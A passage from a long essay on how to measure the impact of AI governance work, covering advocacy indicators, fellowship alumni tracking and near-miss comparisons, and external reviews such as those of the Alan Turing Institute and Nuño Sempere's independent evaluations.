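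Invitations to give evidence are less informative. LawAI's director spoke to a European Parliament committee in July 2025 and recommended building AI agents to obey the law and strengthening the European AI Office. Under the suggested indicator, his appearance alone would have counted as a success. A better indicator would be whether the committee's later reports or amendments took up either recommendation.

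For advocacy, the strongest indicator is the survival of a clause that somebody seriously tried to remove. A group can record each attempt and how it responded. The count of sponsors needs a correction, because a group may choose to meet legislators who were already likely to sponsor the bill. Before each meeting, the group could write down the chance that the legislator would sponsor the bill anyway. If it meets 20 legislators whose chances average 30 per cent, it should expect six sponsors, so if 11 sign up, it might have persuaded about five. The commenter also sensibly suggested giving more weight to coalition members that are new to the issue, since organisations that sign every letter on AI add little to the next one.

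All of these indicators measure only successes, so a group could score well on every one while doing damage elsewhere. The group should also track a few losses, such as legislators who withdrew their support, offices that stopped replying, and amendments that made a bill worse after the group had lobbied on it.

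## Tracking what alumni of fellowships do

Training programmes try to change who works on AI policy, so they usually measure their results by counting the jobs their alumni take. This is a reasonable start, because an alumna may need ten years to reach a post where she can improve an important decision, but anyone can see within a year, often from her LinkedIn profile, whether she has a job in the field. The count does not show what she would be doing if the programme had rejected her, or whether she does the job better than the person who would otherwise have had it.

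### What a sound record contains

A programme should track everyone who took part, including those who dropped out, because staff remember a fellow who went to work in the US Senate better than one who returned to consulting. It should record the job each person holds at fixed dates, such as 12 and 36 months after the fellowship. If it instead records the best job each person has held so far, its results can't get worse, even when people leave the field. It should define its job categories before looking anyone up, and report how many people it could not trace.

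The table shows what such a record might look like for 81 fellows. All the figures are invented.

| Where the fellows are | After 12 months | After 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI governance, in government | 15 | 12 |
| AI governance, at an AI company | 10 | 19 |
| AI governance, at a think tank, university or charity | 24 | 15 |
| Technical AI safety | 6 | 7 |
| Graduate study | 10 | 4 |
| Temporary role or another fellowship | 6 | 3 |
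| Other work | 5 | 11 |
| Unknown | 5 | 10 |

After one year, 49 of the 81 alumni (60 per cent) work in AI governance. After three years, 46 (57 per cent) do. A programme that left out the people it could not trace would report 49 of 76 (64 per cent) and then 46 of 71 (65 per cent), so a small fall would look like a small rise. The totals also don't show the main change, which is that the number at AI companies has almost doubled.

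### What the programmes publish

GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of its former fellows hold a longer-term AI governance job one year after finishing. The others are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, in which GovAI includes other kinds of AI safety work. GovAI measures this at a fixed time and defines the category of jobs fairly strictly, but it does not say how many alumni the figure covers or how many it failed to trace. None of the 2025 fellows had been out for a year when the report appeared in early 2026, so the figure must come from earlier and much smaller cohorts.

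GovAI gives two numbers for its 2025 fellows, 81 and 74, without explaining the difference. The higher one is probably right. The report describes the 2025 cohort as a 125 per cent increase on the 36 fellows of 2024, and says that 100 fellows in 2026 would be nearly 25 per cent more. Both percentages fit only 81. The lower number may be an earlier count or leave some people out. If 60 per cent of the 2025 fellows go on to work in the field, that is 49 people on one count and 44 on the other, so GovAI should establish which number is correct before it follows them up. It has now built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, and could use it to publish a table like the one above without naming anybody.

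IAPS accounted for all 12 of its 2024 fellows by name, which few programmes do. Seven had taken or accepted a new position, three were continuing with organisations they already worked for or with, one was moving to another fellowship alongside a PhD, and one was still looking for a role. The success rate is 58 per cent if an evaluator counts only new positions, and 92 per cent if they count any continuing work in the field. Three of the seven joined The Future Society, the think tank where they had done their fellowship projects, so the fellowship may have served partly as a trial period before hiring. IAPS's page describes only what the fellows did next. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* gives biographies of the following year's group, but lists current jobs for some and only past work for others, which is not enough to calculate a rate.

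ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, publishes selected successes. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows supported, and includes 12 testimonials and a list of 27 alumni with their employers. Those 27 are at most 14 per cent of the total, and the page leaves out what the rest are doing. The list is also undated, and it places one alumna at GovAI although, according to her profile on the same page, she has since moved to Microsoft. GovAI includes Microsoft among the places its own scholars went in 2025, so the two programmes may be counting the same job.

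Such double counting is probably common. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses 647 profiles from nine fellowships and finds that 21.5 per cent of the people had done at least one other fellowship. It also estimates that about 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety. This figure includes technical research and has no fixed date, so it does not contradict GovAI's 60 per cent. The compiler used AI tools and quick personal judgements to decide who counted, and calls the result "directional".

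MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers, is more open than most about missing survey responses. MATS (2024) surveyed roughly 157 alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those 72, about 56 (78 per cent) were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The true rate among all the alumni was therefore between 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90 per cent, if all of them did. Readers can calculate this range only because MATS published the response rate. Its recruitment post for summer 2026 states that about 80 per cent of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but doesn't give the source of that figure.

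### People who would have entered the field anyway

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its 81 places in 2025, or about 220 for each place. In 2023, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it had 670 applications for what must have been 24 places, or about 28 for each. A panel with so many applicants picks people who have relevant experience and badly want to work on AI policy, and many of them would probably have entered the field without help. Even if the fellowship taught them nothing, most might still be in the field a year later. The share of fellows who stay in the field could also rise from year to year just because competition for places had increased.

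The simplest way to estimate how alumni would have fared without a fellowship is to ask them. In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50 per cent. Alumni know things about their prospects that outsiders don't, but they cannot observe the career they would otherwise have had, and gratitude may bias their answers. GovAI gives no response rate, and alumni who gained little had less reason to reply. The answers are still useful for planning a better study that compares alumni with similar people who were not fellows. If the fellowship mainly saves people a year, the difference would be large after 12 months but might almost disappear after 36.

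MATS asked its alumni about specific results and reports that 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Pooling the two answers makes the figure hard to interpret, since "possibly" could mean a 20 per cent chance and "probably" an 80 per cent one. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests that many were already committed. MATS also asked whether the programme had done harm, a question other programmes should copy. One respondent said that without MATS they would probably not have gone into technical research, and was unsure whether the change was for the better.

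A programme will get better answers about what fellows would otherwise have done if it asks before anyone knows who has won a place. When MATS reported what scholars in its 2023–24 winter programme might have done instead, the most common answers were independent alignment research without a mentor (24 per cent) and a job at a technology company outside alignment (21 per cent). An application form could ask what applicants would do over the next two years if they were rejected. Some would exaggerate their commitment, but the programme could correct for this by checking what the people it rejected actually did.

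### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes near-miss applicants as people who would have been a good fit but for whom the programme had no room. They had the same ambition as the fellows at the same time, and the panel rated them nearly as highly, so their later careers are a fair guide to what the fellows would have done without the fellowship.

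The best study of this kind is *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), which followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four programmes that place people in American government, including the federal Presidential Management Fellows Program. It used career histories from public professional profiles, so it did not depend on survey responses. It then compared how much each group's employment changed, which removes any constant difference between the groups. Suppose the share working in government rose from 10 per cent before applying to 70 per cent afterwards among fellows, and from 15 to 45 per cent among finalists. The estimated effect would be 60 minus 30, or 30 percentage points.

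Those rates are invented, but Linos and colleagues also found a 30-point gap in the year after the fellowship. The gap then narrowed but remained statistically significant for eight years. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed. Finalists more often worked in universities, professional services and private companies. However, 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards, so a programme that reported only its alumni's jobs would have claimed credit for many careers that would have happened anyway.

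The finalists may not have been a perfect comparison group. Depending on the programme, they had either failed to get an offer or not found a placement. If interviewers turned people down because they seemed likely to leave government soon, the 30 points reflect the interviewers' skill at selection as well as the effect of the fellowship. The host agencies could also hire some fellows directly at the end, without the usual federal hiring process. A three-month research fellowship at a think tank cannot offer this benefit.

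An evaluator who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026, including ERA, MATS and the Horizon Fellowship, could not find one that had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Most of them score applications and keep contact details, so they already have the list they need for one. ML4Good, which runs short courses, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment and promising to try such a comparison for its next intake.

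A few related programmes have tried something similar. One fellowship in the effective altruism movement contacted its 30 best rejected applicants, and 14 replied. Ten of these had done nothing similar to the programme, which suggests that it gave its fellows something they would not easily have found elsewhere. But the other 16 did not reply, so the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 26 of the 30. Non-Trivial, a fellowship for young people, surveyed both fellows and finalists and got a response rate of 36 per cent. Its summary highlights successes, such as alumni who helped write a UN report, but does not compare the two groups. An organisation that runs programmes for talented teenagers rigorously followed up one of its residential fellowships, found disappointing results, and then gave such programmes a lower priority.

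Suppose GovAI compared its 81 fellows with 81 near-miss applicants, and found that 60 per cent of the fellows and 40 per cent of the near misses worked in AI governance a year later. The gap is 20 points, or about 16 people. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 81 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 81) ≈ 7.7 percentage points,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points, or from 4 to 28 people. GovAI could be fairly confident that the fellows did better, but not whether the fellowship had added a handful of people to the field or more than two dozen.

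A programme with many applicants close to the cut-off could also use their scores, in a regression discontinuity design. The evaluator plots later employment against application score and looks for a jump at the cut-off. If the employment rate rises smoothly with the score but jumps by 15 percentage points at the cut-off, differences between applicants alone cannot explain the jump. Most AI safety programmes admit too few people for this, so several would have to pool their data. They would also need a lawful basis for using applicants' data, such as consent to the research, which applicants could give by ticking a box on the application form.

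However, some applicants who narrowly miss a place at one fellowship join another a few months later. If GovAI's near misses went to ERA and did as well as GovAI's fellows, the comparison would show that GovAI is no better than ERA, but not whether the field needs fellowships at all.

### A lottery for the last places

A lottery removes the doubt about whether near misses were slightly weaker. GovAI could admit its 60 strongest applicants as usual, then draw lots for the remaining 21 places among the next 42, whom it considers equally good. On average, the only difference between the winners and the losers would be the fellowship. With the same rates of 60 and 40 per cent, a single draw would give a margin of error of 30 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. After five annual draws, the margin would be about 13 points.

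The head of MATS has objected to randomising its admissions. He expects AI to match human abilities within a few years, so every intake matters, and slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of mentors, who are scarcer than fellows. The mentors also work unpaid and choose their own fellows, and they might leave if MATS assigned them fellows by lot. Finally, the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

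His point about mentors is a good reason for MATS not to randomise a whole intake, but it applies less when the programme's own staff choose between applicants they cannot tell apart. One researcher compared early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The ratings typically changed by more than a point, and one of the two who turned out strongest had initially been rated below average. If panels make mistakes of that size, a lottery among the applicants around the cut-off would make selection very little worse. It could also be kinder to those who lose, if the programme gave them a certificate confirming that they had qualified.

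Lotteries and near-miss comparisons measure the effect on people near the cut-off, and someone who has helped to run ML4Good courses thinks those are the wrong people to study. He expects the best three people in a group of 15 to often achieve more than the other 12 combined. One MATS alum, for example, said in the programme's survey that the model-testing group Apollo Research would not exist without it. A count of careers gives the founder of such an organisation the same weight as a junior analyst. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Both may be right, and a lottery among applicants near the cut-off would not show how much the fellowship helps the strongest ones. Its result would help GovAI decide whether to grow from 80 places to 100, but would be little help in deciding whether to run the fellowship at all.

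### Posts that somebody else would have filled

Even a perfect comparison of two groups can mislead if their members compete for the same jobs. In the example, 49 fellows and 32 near misses work in AI governance, which makes 81 people in total. Suppose employers had exactly 81 posts for these 162 people. Without the fellowship, employers would have filled the same 81 posts, perhaps with about 40 people from each group. The fellowship would have moved eight or nine jobs from near misses to fellows without adding anybody to the field, yet the gap between the groups would still be 20 points.

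The truth will usually lie somewhere in between. If employers would have found an equally able person for half of the 16 extra placements, the fellowship added eight people, or about 2 to 14 given the uncertainty in the original comparison. If they would have found one for three quarters, it added four. The people who lost out may also have done something useful elsewhere, which would reduce the gain further if that work would otherwise have gone undone.

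The share probably varies a lot by type of job. One review of the field estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, so an employer with a junior research post should have plenty of good candidates. The review also found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers. GovAI has seen growing demand for non-research staff, and planned a trial track in summer 2026 for fellows with backgrounds in communications, management and fundraising. That track may produce fewer but more valuable placements, so GovAI should report them separately.

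Employers are the best source of evidence. When an organisation hires an alumnus, the programme could ask the hiring manager who else was on the shortlist and what would have happened if the alumnus had not applied. The hire implies much more impact if the post would otherwise have stayed empty for six months than if two other candidates were just as good. Managers may flatter the programme, but they are much less likely to if an outsider asks them within a week of the decision. One careers organisation came close to this by reporting 15 placements in which the employer hired somebody it was not otherwise considering.

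A programme can be useful even if every post would have been filled without it. Employers save time when a fellowship has already screened thousands of applicants, and they may fill a post months sooner. Because these benefits go to employers, a programme that claims them should ask employers how much time it saved.

### What a placement achieves

In the donor adviser's anecdote about a memo to the National Security Council, the administration did the opposite of what the alumnus recommended, but the placement had still partly succeeded. The alumnus had reached a post close to an important decision, and colleagues trusted him or her to write the advice. The organisation was entitled to report both outcomes if it also reported the decision. One rejected memo is weak evidence against the programme, because officials reject most advice. If such a memo has a one in five chance of changing a decision,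 we should expect four failures for every success. It would be more worrying if ten alumni in similar posts had written memos for five years and none could point to a decision that had changed.

The adviser concludes that keeping someone in a target institution for 24 months should count as success only if the programme can also show that the person could influence decisions. He is right that time in post is a poor measure, but some programmes would find his standard hard to apply. A Horizon fellow takes direction from the host office, and Horizon says it does not pursue particular policies, so it could hardly score fellows on how far they had moved policy in a direction it liked. It could instead ask their supervisors, in confidence, which decisions a fellow had worked on, whether the fellow knew things colleagues did not, and whether the office would pay for such a person itself. If an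 office creates a permanent post after hosting a fellow for free, that is better evidence than a testimonial.

Alumni who join AI companies are harder to score because observers disagree about whether they are successes. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the employers where its 2025 graduates have found "influential roles". Someone on a company's safety team may be able to stop a dangerous release that no outsider would hear about in time. Critics think such people give their skills and credibility to the companies creating the risk, and leave fewer independent experts to advise governments.

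It is often hard to tell from a job title whether an alumnus works on AI safety. In the corrected version of its survey report, MATS quotes three unnamed alumni who classed their work as AI capabilities, meaning work on making AI more powerful. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage in building a model, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was helping to start companies meant to improve safety. In the larger set of 647 profiles, the compiler estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

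A programme should therefore publish each fellow's employer and type of team, and let readers decide how much each kind of job counts. In the invented record of 81 fellows, 49 worked in AI governance after a year, ten of them at AI companies. A donor who thinks company jobs are worth nothing would count 39 successes, and one who thinks each company job cancels out a job elsewhere would count 29. After three years, 46 fellows worked in AI governance, 19 of them at companies, so the same donors would count 27 and 8, even though the total had fallen by only three.

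Critics who object to fellows joining AI companies also need to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. If 12 per cent of fellows join AI companies but 20 per cent of those applicants do, the fellowship may be keeping people out of the companies, and a donor who dislikes such jobs should count that in its favour.

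## Reviews by outside evaluators

A fellowship that compares its alumni with near-miss applicants still decides what to count and what to publish. An *external review*, in which people who do not work for the organisation assess it, leaves fewer of those decisions to the organisation, and how many it keeps depends mostly on who ordered the review.

| Who orders the review | What the reviewers can see | Whom they may not want to offend | Who decides whether to publish |
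| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A public funder | Accounts, plans and staff, because the organisation needs the money | The funder and its ministers | The funder |
| The organisation itself | Whatever it chooses to show them, which may include confidential files | The client | The client, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Nobody | Public documents, and anyone willing to talk | Friends and possible employers in the field | The critic |

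Most AI governance organisations rely on private donations, so no public body has to review them. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is a useful comparison because it has had two official reviews in three years. Policy advice is only part of its work, which also includes training data scientists and doing research on subjects from air traffic control to health.

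### The first Turing review

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which provides the institute's core funding, ordered the first review in 2023 and published it as *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. Its six other outside members came from universities, the quantum industry, the Department for Transport and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. EPSRC staff acted as secretariat, and an EPSRC director, Kedar Pandya, advised the panel, signed off its text and wrote EPSRC's response to it. That is a lot of involvement for a funder, although the panel criticised EPSRC for funding the institute one year at a time.

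The panel had to judge the quality of the institute's programme, its strategy, its leadership, its value for money and what it added to the work of others. Members read the institute's documents and interviewed at least 59 people, 35 of whom held a post, board seat, fellowship or advisory role there. Auditors from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, separately examined the institute's governance and its use of public money.

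Few AI governance organisations could afford a review on this scale. The panel's rules required at least four members at interviews with the institute's people and two at the others. If each interview took an hour, the interviews alone used

35 × 4 + 24 × 2 = 188 hours

of senior people's time, or about five working weeks. Two reviewers could interview a dozen people about a group of ten staff in 24 hours.

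The panel found "clear value" in the institute's work. It praised Project Bluebird, for example, in which an AI system controlled a section of airspace in live trials. It was much less satisfied with the institute's governance. The founding agreement let every board member veto decisions and over-represented the founding universities, which no longer paid any core funding. The panel also struggled to work out how the institute had spent its core grant, and received no financial plan for the next five years. It therefore could not reliably tell which benefits the grant had paid for, and it did not put a figure on value for money.

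On policy work, the panel found that the institute had produced widely recognised guidance on using AI in government, and that some departments trusted its advice. Others told the panel that the institute could not always respond as quickly as they needed, and placing its staff inside departments had not solved this. The institute also had no single process for checking the quality of advice that went out under its name. Staff writing an annual report would certainly mention the guidance, but they would be unlikely to seek out the departments that had found them too slow.

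The panel made less progress in working out what would have happened without the institute. Some people in British AI believed a single university could have run the institute's programmes, while others told the panel the opposite. The panel reported both views but did not say which programmes a university could have run. It might have got further by picking ten programmes at random and asking two universities whether they would have run each one, and at what cost.

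The panel recommended funding of at least £15 million a year for five more years, on four conditions: new governance, a clearer strategy, an implementation plan and a five-year financial plan. EPSRC could withhold money until the institute met these conditions or agreed a timetable for doing so. No other kind of reviewer has that power behind it. By March 2024 the institute had rewritten its constitutional documents. The new chief executive might have done this anyway, but the change came within months of the panel's draft feedback and addressed its main complaint, so the review probably at least sped it up.

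### A different verdict two years later

Outside critics wanted more drastic action. A report by Tony Blair and William Hague had already recommended winding down the Alan Turing Institute's functions, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt", as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reported.

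UKRI announced the results of a second official review in April 2026, in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers again found scientific excellence, but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". They wanted clearer priorities, stronger governance, the return of outside scientific scrutiny, and better relations with the people the institute serves, some of whom should sit on its board. They also wanted the institute and EPSRC to agree a framework for judging value for money, which suggests there was no agreed standard when they judged it unsatisfactory. The announcement does not name the reviewers or describe their evidence, so readers cannot check this verdict as they could the one in 2024.

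The second panel mainly recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. In 2024 the first panel had backed a strategy with three "grand challenges" covering defence and security, the environment, and healthcare. If the institute had responded by expanding its work on climate and health, it would have moved further from what the second panel wanted. The government's wishes had changed in between. In September 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that the institute should move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). An employee quoted in Packer's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* thought one focus was "too narrow". The government replied that an institute so reliant on public money should expect ministers to have a say in its future.

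A public funder's review partly measures how useful an organisation is to the government of the day. That is fair, but an AI governance group that spends a year opposing a minister's bill could have a large impact and still fail such a review.

A funder's access also has limits. UKRI received an anonymous whistleblowing complaint about the institute but did not investigate it. According to Lord Vallance's answer, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, this was because the institute is independent and handles complaints about itself. He said UKRI passed the complaint on and later received the response to an independent review of it.

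Judgements about leaders also go out of date quickly. The 2024 panel expressed confidence in the incoming chief executive and the chair of the board. Two years later, the institute had another incoming chief executive, and the chair had just left to run the competition regulator, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*.

UKRI gave the Alan Turing Institute until September 2026 to produce a plan with "critical success factors" for independent assessment. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". This is compatible with the April verdict, because an institute can improve and still fall short. How much more it must improve depends on the framework it agrees with EPSRC.

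### How British universities are graded for impact

The UK reviews the impact of its universities in a more standardised way. Every six or seven years the Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades their research, and public bodies use the results to help decide how to share out roughly £2 billion a year. In the latest exercise, which reported in 2022, impact outside academia made up 25 per cent of the grade.

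A department describes each impact in a case study of a few pages, which explains what the research found, who used it and what changed as a result, and lists documents or people that can confirm this. A panel of academics and people who use research outside universities then awards the impact zero to four stars. The panel considers the impact's *reach* (how widely it spread among those it could have affected) and *significance* (how much difference it made to them). The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the impact would have been much smaller or would not have happened.

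Suppose the hypothetical research group that proposed a definition of a serious AI incident belonged to a university. Its paper and briefings would not count as impact. Its case study would need the paper, the committee's draft with the matching definition, and ideally a letter in which a member of the committee's staff explains where the wording came from. The university could mark parts of the case study as confidential, so that the panel could read the letter but the public could not. AI governance organisations could use the same arrangement for advice they cannot discuss openly.

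The rules reward influence that leaves documents behind. They also allow fairly long delays between research and impact. In the latest exercise, the research could date from as early as 2000 for an impact between 2013 and 2020. Preventing harm also counts, but a department has to show that the harm would otherwise have been greater, which it could hardly do for an AI catastrophe.

The REF does not count advice based on a researcher's general expertise unless the department can tie it to particular research. If Dafoe is right that most of the value of AI governance research comes from the experts it trains and makes credible, the REF would miss much of that value. It would also miss most of what Weiss called enlightenment, because officials whose view of a problem changes gradually seldom write a letter saying so. Two universities can each claim the same law if both contributed materially,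 so adding up the cases would not give a reliable national total.

The largest omission is research that failed to have an impact. A department with fewer than 20 researchers submitted only two cases, and naturally chose its best. Nationally, about half of the impact that universities submitted got the top grade, but this is weak evidence of how often research has an impact.

A funder of AI governance work could copy the panel but have it also review projects drawn at random. Suppose two groups have each completed 40 projects, and that four of the first group's influenced a policy and 16 of the second's did. The best two cases from each group might look equally impressive. But if the funder drew five projects at random from each group's full list, the chance that none of the five had influenced a policy would be 57 per cent for the first group and 6 per cent for the second. The panel would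 have more to read, but it would see work that the groups did not choose to show it.

### Paying for one's own review

An organisation that no funder reviews can hire an evaluator itself. AI Safety Camp, where people new to AI safety try out research in teams, paid the consultancy Arb to assess its impact. The organisers had too few staff to follow up with participants properly, and they wanted to test their belief that the camp worked.

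A sceptic replied that people very rarely manage to publicly criticise somebody who is paying them. One of the organisers answered that they had asked for an honest assessment, had not tried to influence it, and were unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found. The sceptic thought a one-off contract helped only a little, because evaluators feel indebted to their clients and will have other clients later. He would trust a paid evaluator more if it had a long record of neutral reports.

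He is right to discount a favourable report, though it need not be worthless. Suppose a paid evaluator writes favourably about 95 per cent of the programmes that work and 70 per cent of those that do not. A donor who gave the programme a 50 per cent chance of working should then raise it to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58 per cent.

Suppose a programme has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and an evaluator with no ties to it would write favourably about 80 per cent of good programmes and 20 per cent of bad ones. A favourable report from this evaluator would raise the chance that the programme is good to 80 per cent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 20 per cent. Suppose a paid evaluator would write unfavourably about only 5 per cent of good programmes and 30 per cent of bad ones. An unfavourable report from the paid evaluator should lower the chance further, to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30),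 or about 14 per cent, because a paid evaluator criticises a client only when the evidence is hard to avoid.

Donors will see an unfavourable report only if the organisation under review has to publish it, so the contract matters more than the evaluator's good intentions. The contract should require the organisation to publish the report whatever its conclusions, and allow it to correct factual errors but not change the evaluator's judgements. The evaluator should choose interviewees from a full list of participants or officials, because the organisation will otherwise suggest people who liked its work. It also helps if a funder pays for the review, although the evaluator may then worry about what the funder wants to hear.

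Few outside evaluations of AI governance organisations or their funders are public, and their own summaries are no substitute. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025*, for example, lists 17 funding partners, 60 organisations and 14 fellows supported, and 27 countries. An evaluator of such a fund has to estimate both how likely a grantee was to find the money elsewhere and how likely the policy was to pass without the grantee. If a campaign raised a law's chance of passing by 15 percentage points, and there was a 40 per cent chance that the grantee would have had to drop the campaign without the grant, the grant raised the law's chance by only 6 percentage points. To check such figures, the evaluator could trace the main claim of each of ten randomly chosen grantees, and ask rejected applicants whether they did the work anyway.

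A research institute could make an outside evaluation cheaper by listing signs of success in advance, as the Ada Lovelace Institute did in its 2021–24 strategy. An evaluator can then ask officials and companies which of those signs have appeared.

### Critics whom nobody hired

The best-known independent reviews in this field came from people who wrote them on their own initiative. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere examined several groups that try to improve the long-term future, mostly by preventing catastrophes. For most of them, he listed the questions one would have to answer to estimate the group's impact. He gave tentative answers based on public documents, his own judgement and colleagues' impressions, and stated how confident he was.

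Sempere's review of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) shows how an outside evaluator can test an organisation's claims about its impact. ALLFED studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. It had published a model that gave a 95 per cent chance that extra money for its work would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere put his own estimates into the model and got 50 per cent. He still thought the case for working on the problem was fairly solid, but he no longer trusted the 95 per cent figure. He could check it only because the model was public. He also asked ALLFED for its budget and staff numbers, which were not on its website, and had received no answer when he published.

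An independent critic also chooses the standard for judging an organisation. When Sempere looked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, he skimmed its researchers' past work and sorted the researchers by whether he thought that work was valuable. He considered about five aligned with his own aims and 14 unaligned or unproductive, and was unsure of four. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective", and his sorting did measure agreement with him more than influence on anybody else.

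The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, did work closer to AI governance. Sempere divided this work into congressional testimony, research, media appearances, translations and forecasting. He read seven pieces of testimony and found them thoughtful, but could not tell whether they had affected policy. The testimony was also hard to attribute to CSET, because one of the seven witnesses gave his employer as OpenAI and another as the Center for the Governance of AI.

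Sempere also considered whether CSET had done harm. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET's creation, it worried that drawing attention to AI and security could lead to premature regulation. Sempere concluded that CSET had mostly communicated carefully and that its testimony had probably done no harm. But he thought CSET might come to look partisan, since some of its positions, such as welcoming talented people from China, matched one party's. He described his understanding of CSET's impact as fuzzy. His most useful suggestion was to wait until the end of President Biden's term and count how many of CSET's recommendations the administration had adopted. That term ended in January 2025, so anyone can now do the count, though they would still need to trace whether CSET influenced each adoption.

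In another review, he was fairly positive about the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, and saw three main risks: that it would put politicians off long-term thinking, outgrow its leaders, or keep a better organisation from starting. The group instead stopped because nobody could replace one member of staff during a family emergency. An insider would probably have seen how few people the group depended on, and an outsider could have found out by asking what would happen if one of them left.

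Sempere counted two significant errors and about six minor ones in his earlier review of 24 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund. In another review, of ten prize-winning forum posts, he found significant errors in at least three of his assessments. Together that makes at least five significant errors in 34 assessments, or about 15 per cent. He warned readers not to use the 2021 evaluations for real decisions as they stood. Few reviewers publish an error rate, so other reviews may contain at least as many mistakes.

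Critics could avoid some of these errors by sending a draft to the organisation and giving it a week to correct the facts. Two uncommissioned assessments of AI Safety Camp appeared before the evaluators had spoken to anyone who ran it, in one case because of a misunderstanding. A critic who shares a draft still decides what to publish, but loses a little of the freedom that comes from not knowing the people involved.

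### The search for a common unit

Sempere had hoped to find out whether numerical evaluation could work for these organisations, but he did not rank them. To do so, he would have had to quantify his remaining uncertainties and then convert each organisation's results into the same unit. GiveWell can compare malaria nets with vitamin supplements because both save lives, but congressional testimony and research on emergency food have no such obvious common measure.

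*Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee🔹, 2023), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an attempt to supply one. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, used the *microdoom*, a reduction of one in a million in the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He imagined a project to pass a law on training the most advanced models. He gave the law a 4 per cent chance of passing and guessed that it would then cut the risk by 1 percentage point, so the project was worth

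0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

For a year's work by an average researcher from the MATS programme, he supposed that the whole field had so far spent 3,000 person-years on solving 1 per cent of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what survival required. That gives

0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000 ≈ 0.0000017, or 1.7 microdooms.

On these figures the law is worth more than 200 years of research. Larsen called both estimates terrible, and noted that the law might create a licensing body that companies soon controlled, in which case it could raise the risk by 5 points. If the chance of that happening to a law that passed is p, and the law otherwise works as he hoped, the project has a positive expected value only when

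(1 − p) × 1 > p × 5,

which means that p must be below one in six. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a failure well enough to be sure which side of one in six it falls on. The calculation cannot tell a donor whether to fund the law, but it does show that the donor should ask who would control the licensing body before comparing laws with researchers.

Larsen thought that ten hours of work on each estimate could greatly narrow the uncertainty. Another participant doubted this, and pointed out that "half of what survival required" could mean half the work or half the risk. He worried that a single figure would mislead donors who did not know how uncertain it was, and preferred that organisations publish their own rough calculations so that readers could see their assumptions. Sempere's review of ALLFED supports his view, since the published model made a useful disagreement possible.

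### Why the yearly comparison ended

For several years, a writer using the name Larks published an annual review of AI safety research that also compared the organisations producing it. The last appeared in 2021. In the 2023 discussion, Larks explained that the review had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people it helped. Readers voted for it, but they also voted for posts that took much less effort. Some donors said they had used it, occasionally years later, but they generally did not say how much difference it had made. Larks later learned that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned the reviews, but knew of nothing he had done because of them.

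Others in the discussion suggested reasons why nobody had set up a permanent evaluator. A few large funders made most of the decisions and had their own staff, so public ratings had a small audience. People who could do the job well preferred to work for those funders or on the problems themselves. The field was also friendly, and friends seldom publish candid assessments of each other. One participant added that charity evaluators do best when organisations have a track record and do much the same work for several years, and when good ones still need money.

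Some of this has changed. Several AI governance organisations now have long enough records to assess, and the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of funding. The audience for reviews may also be growing, since most of the donors Future Matters interviewed could not judge what AI governance work achieves. But the work changes faster than it did in 2021, so a yearly comparison of organisations might be out of date within months. An evaluator starting now might do better to publish short reviews of single claims, such as whether a group's research was the source of a clause in a particular law. Each review would take days or weeks, and would still be worth reading after the organisation moved on to other work.

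## How funders judge AI governance organisations

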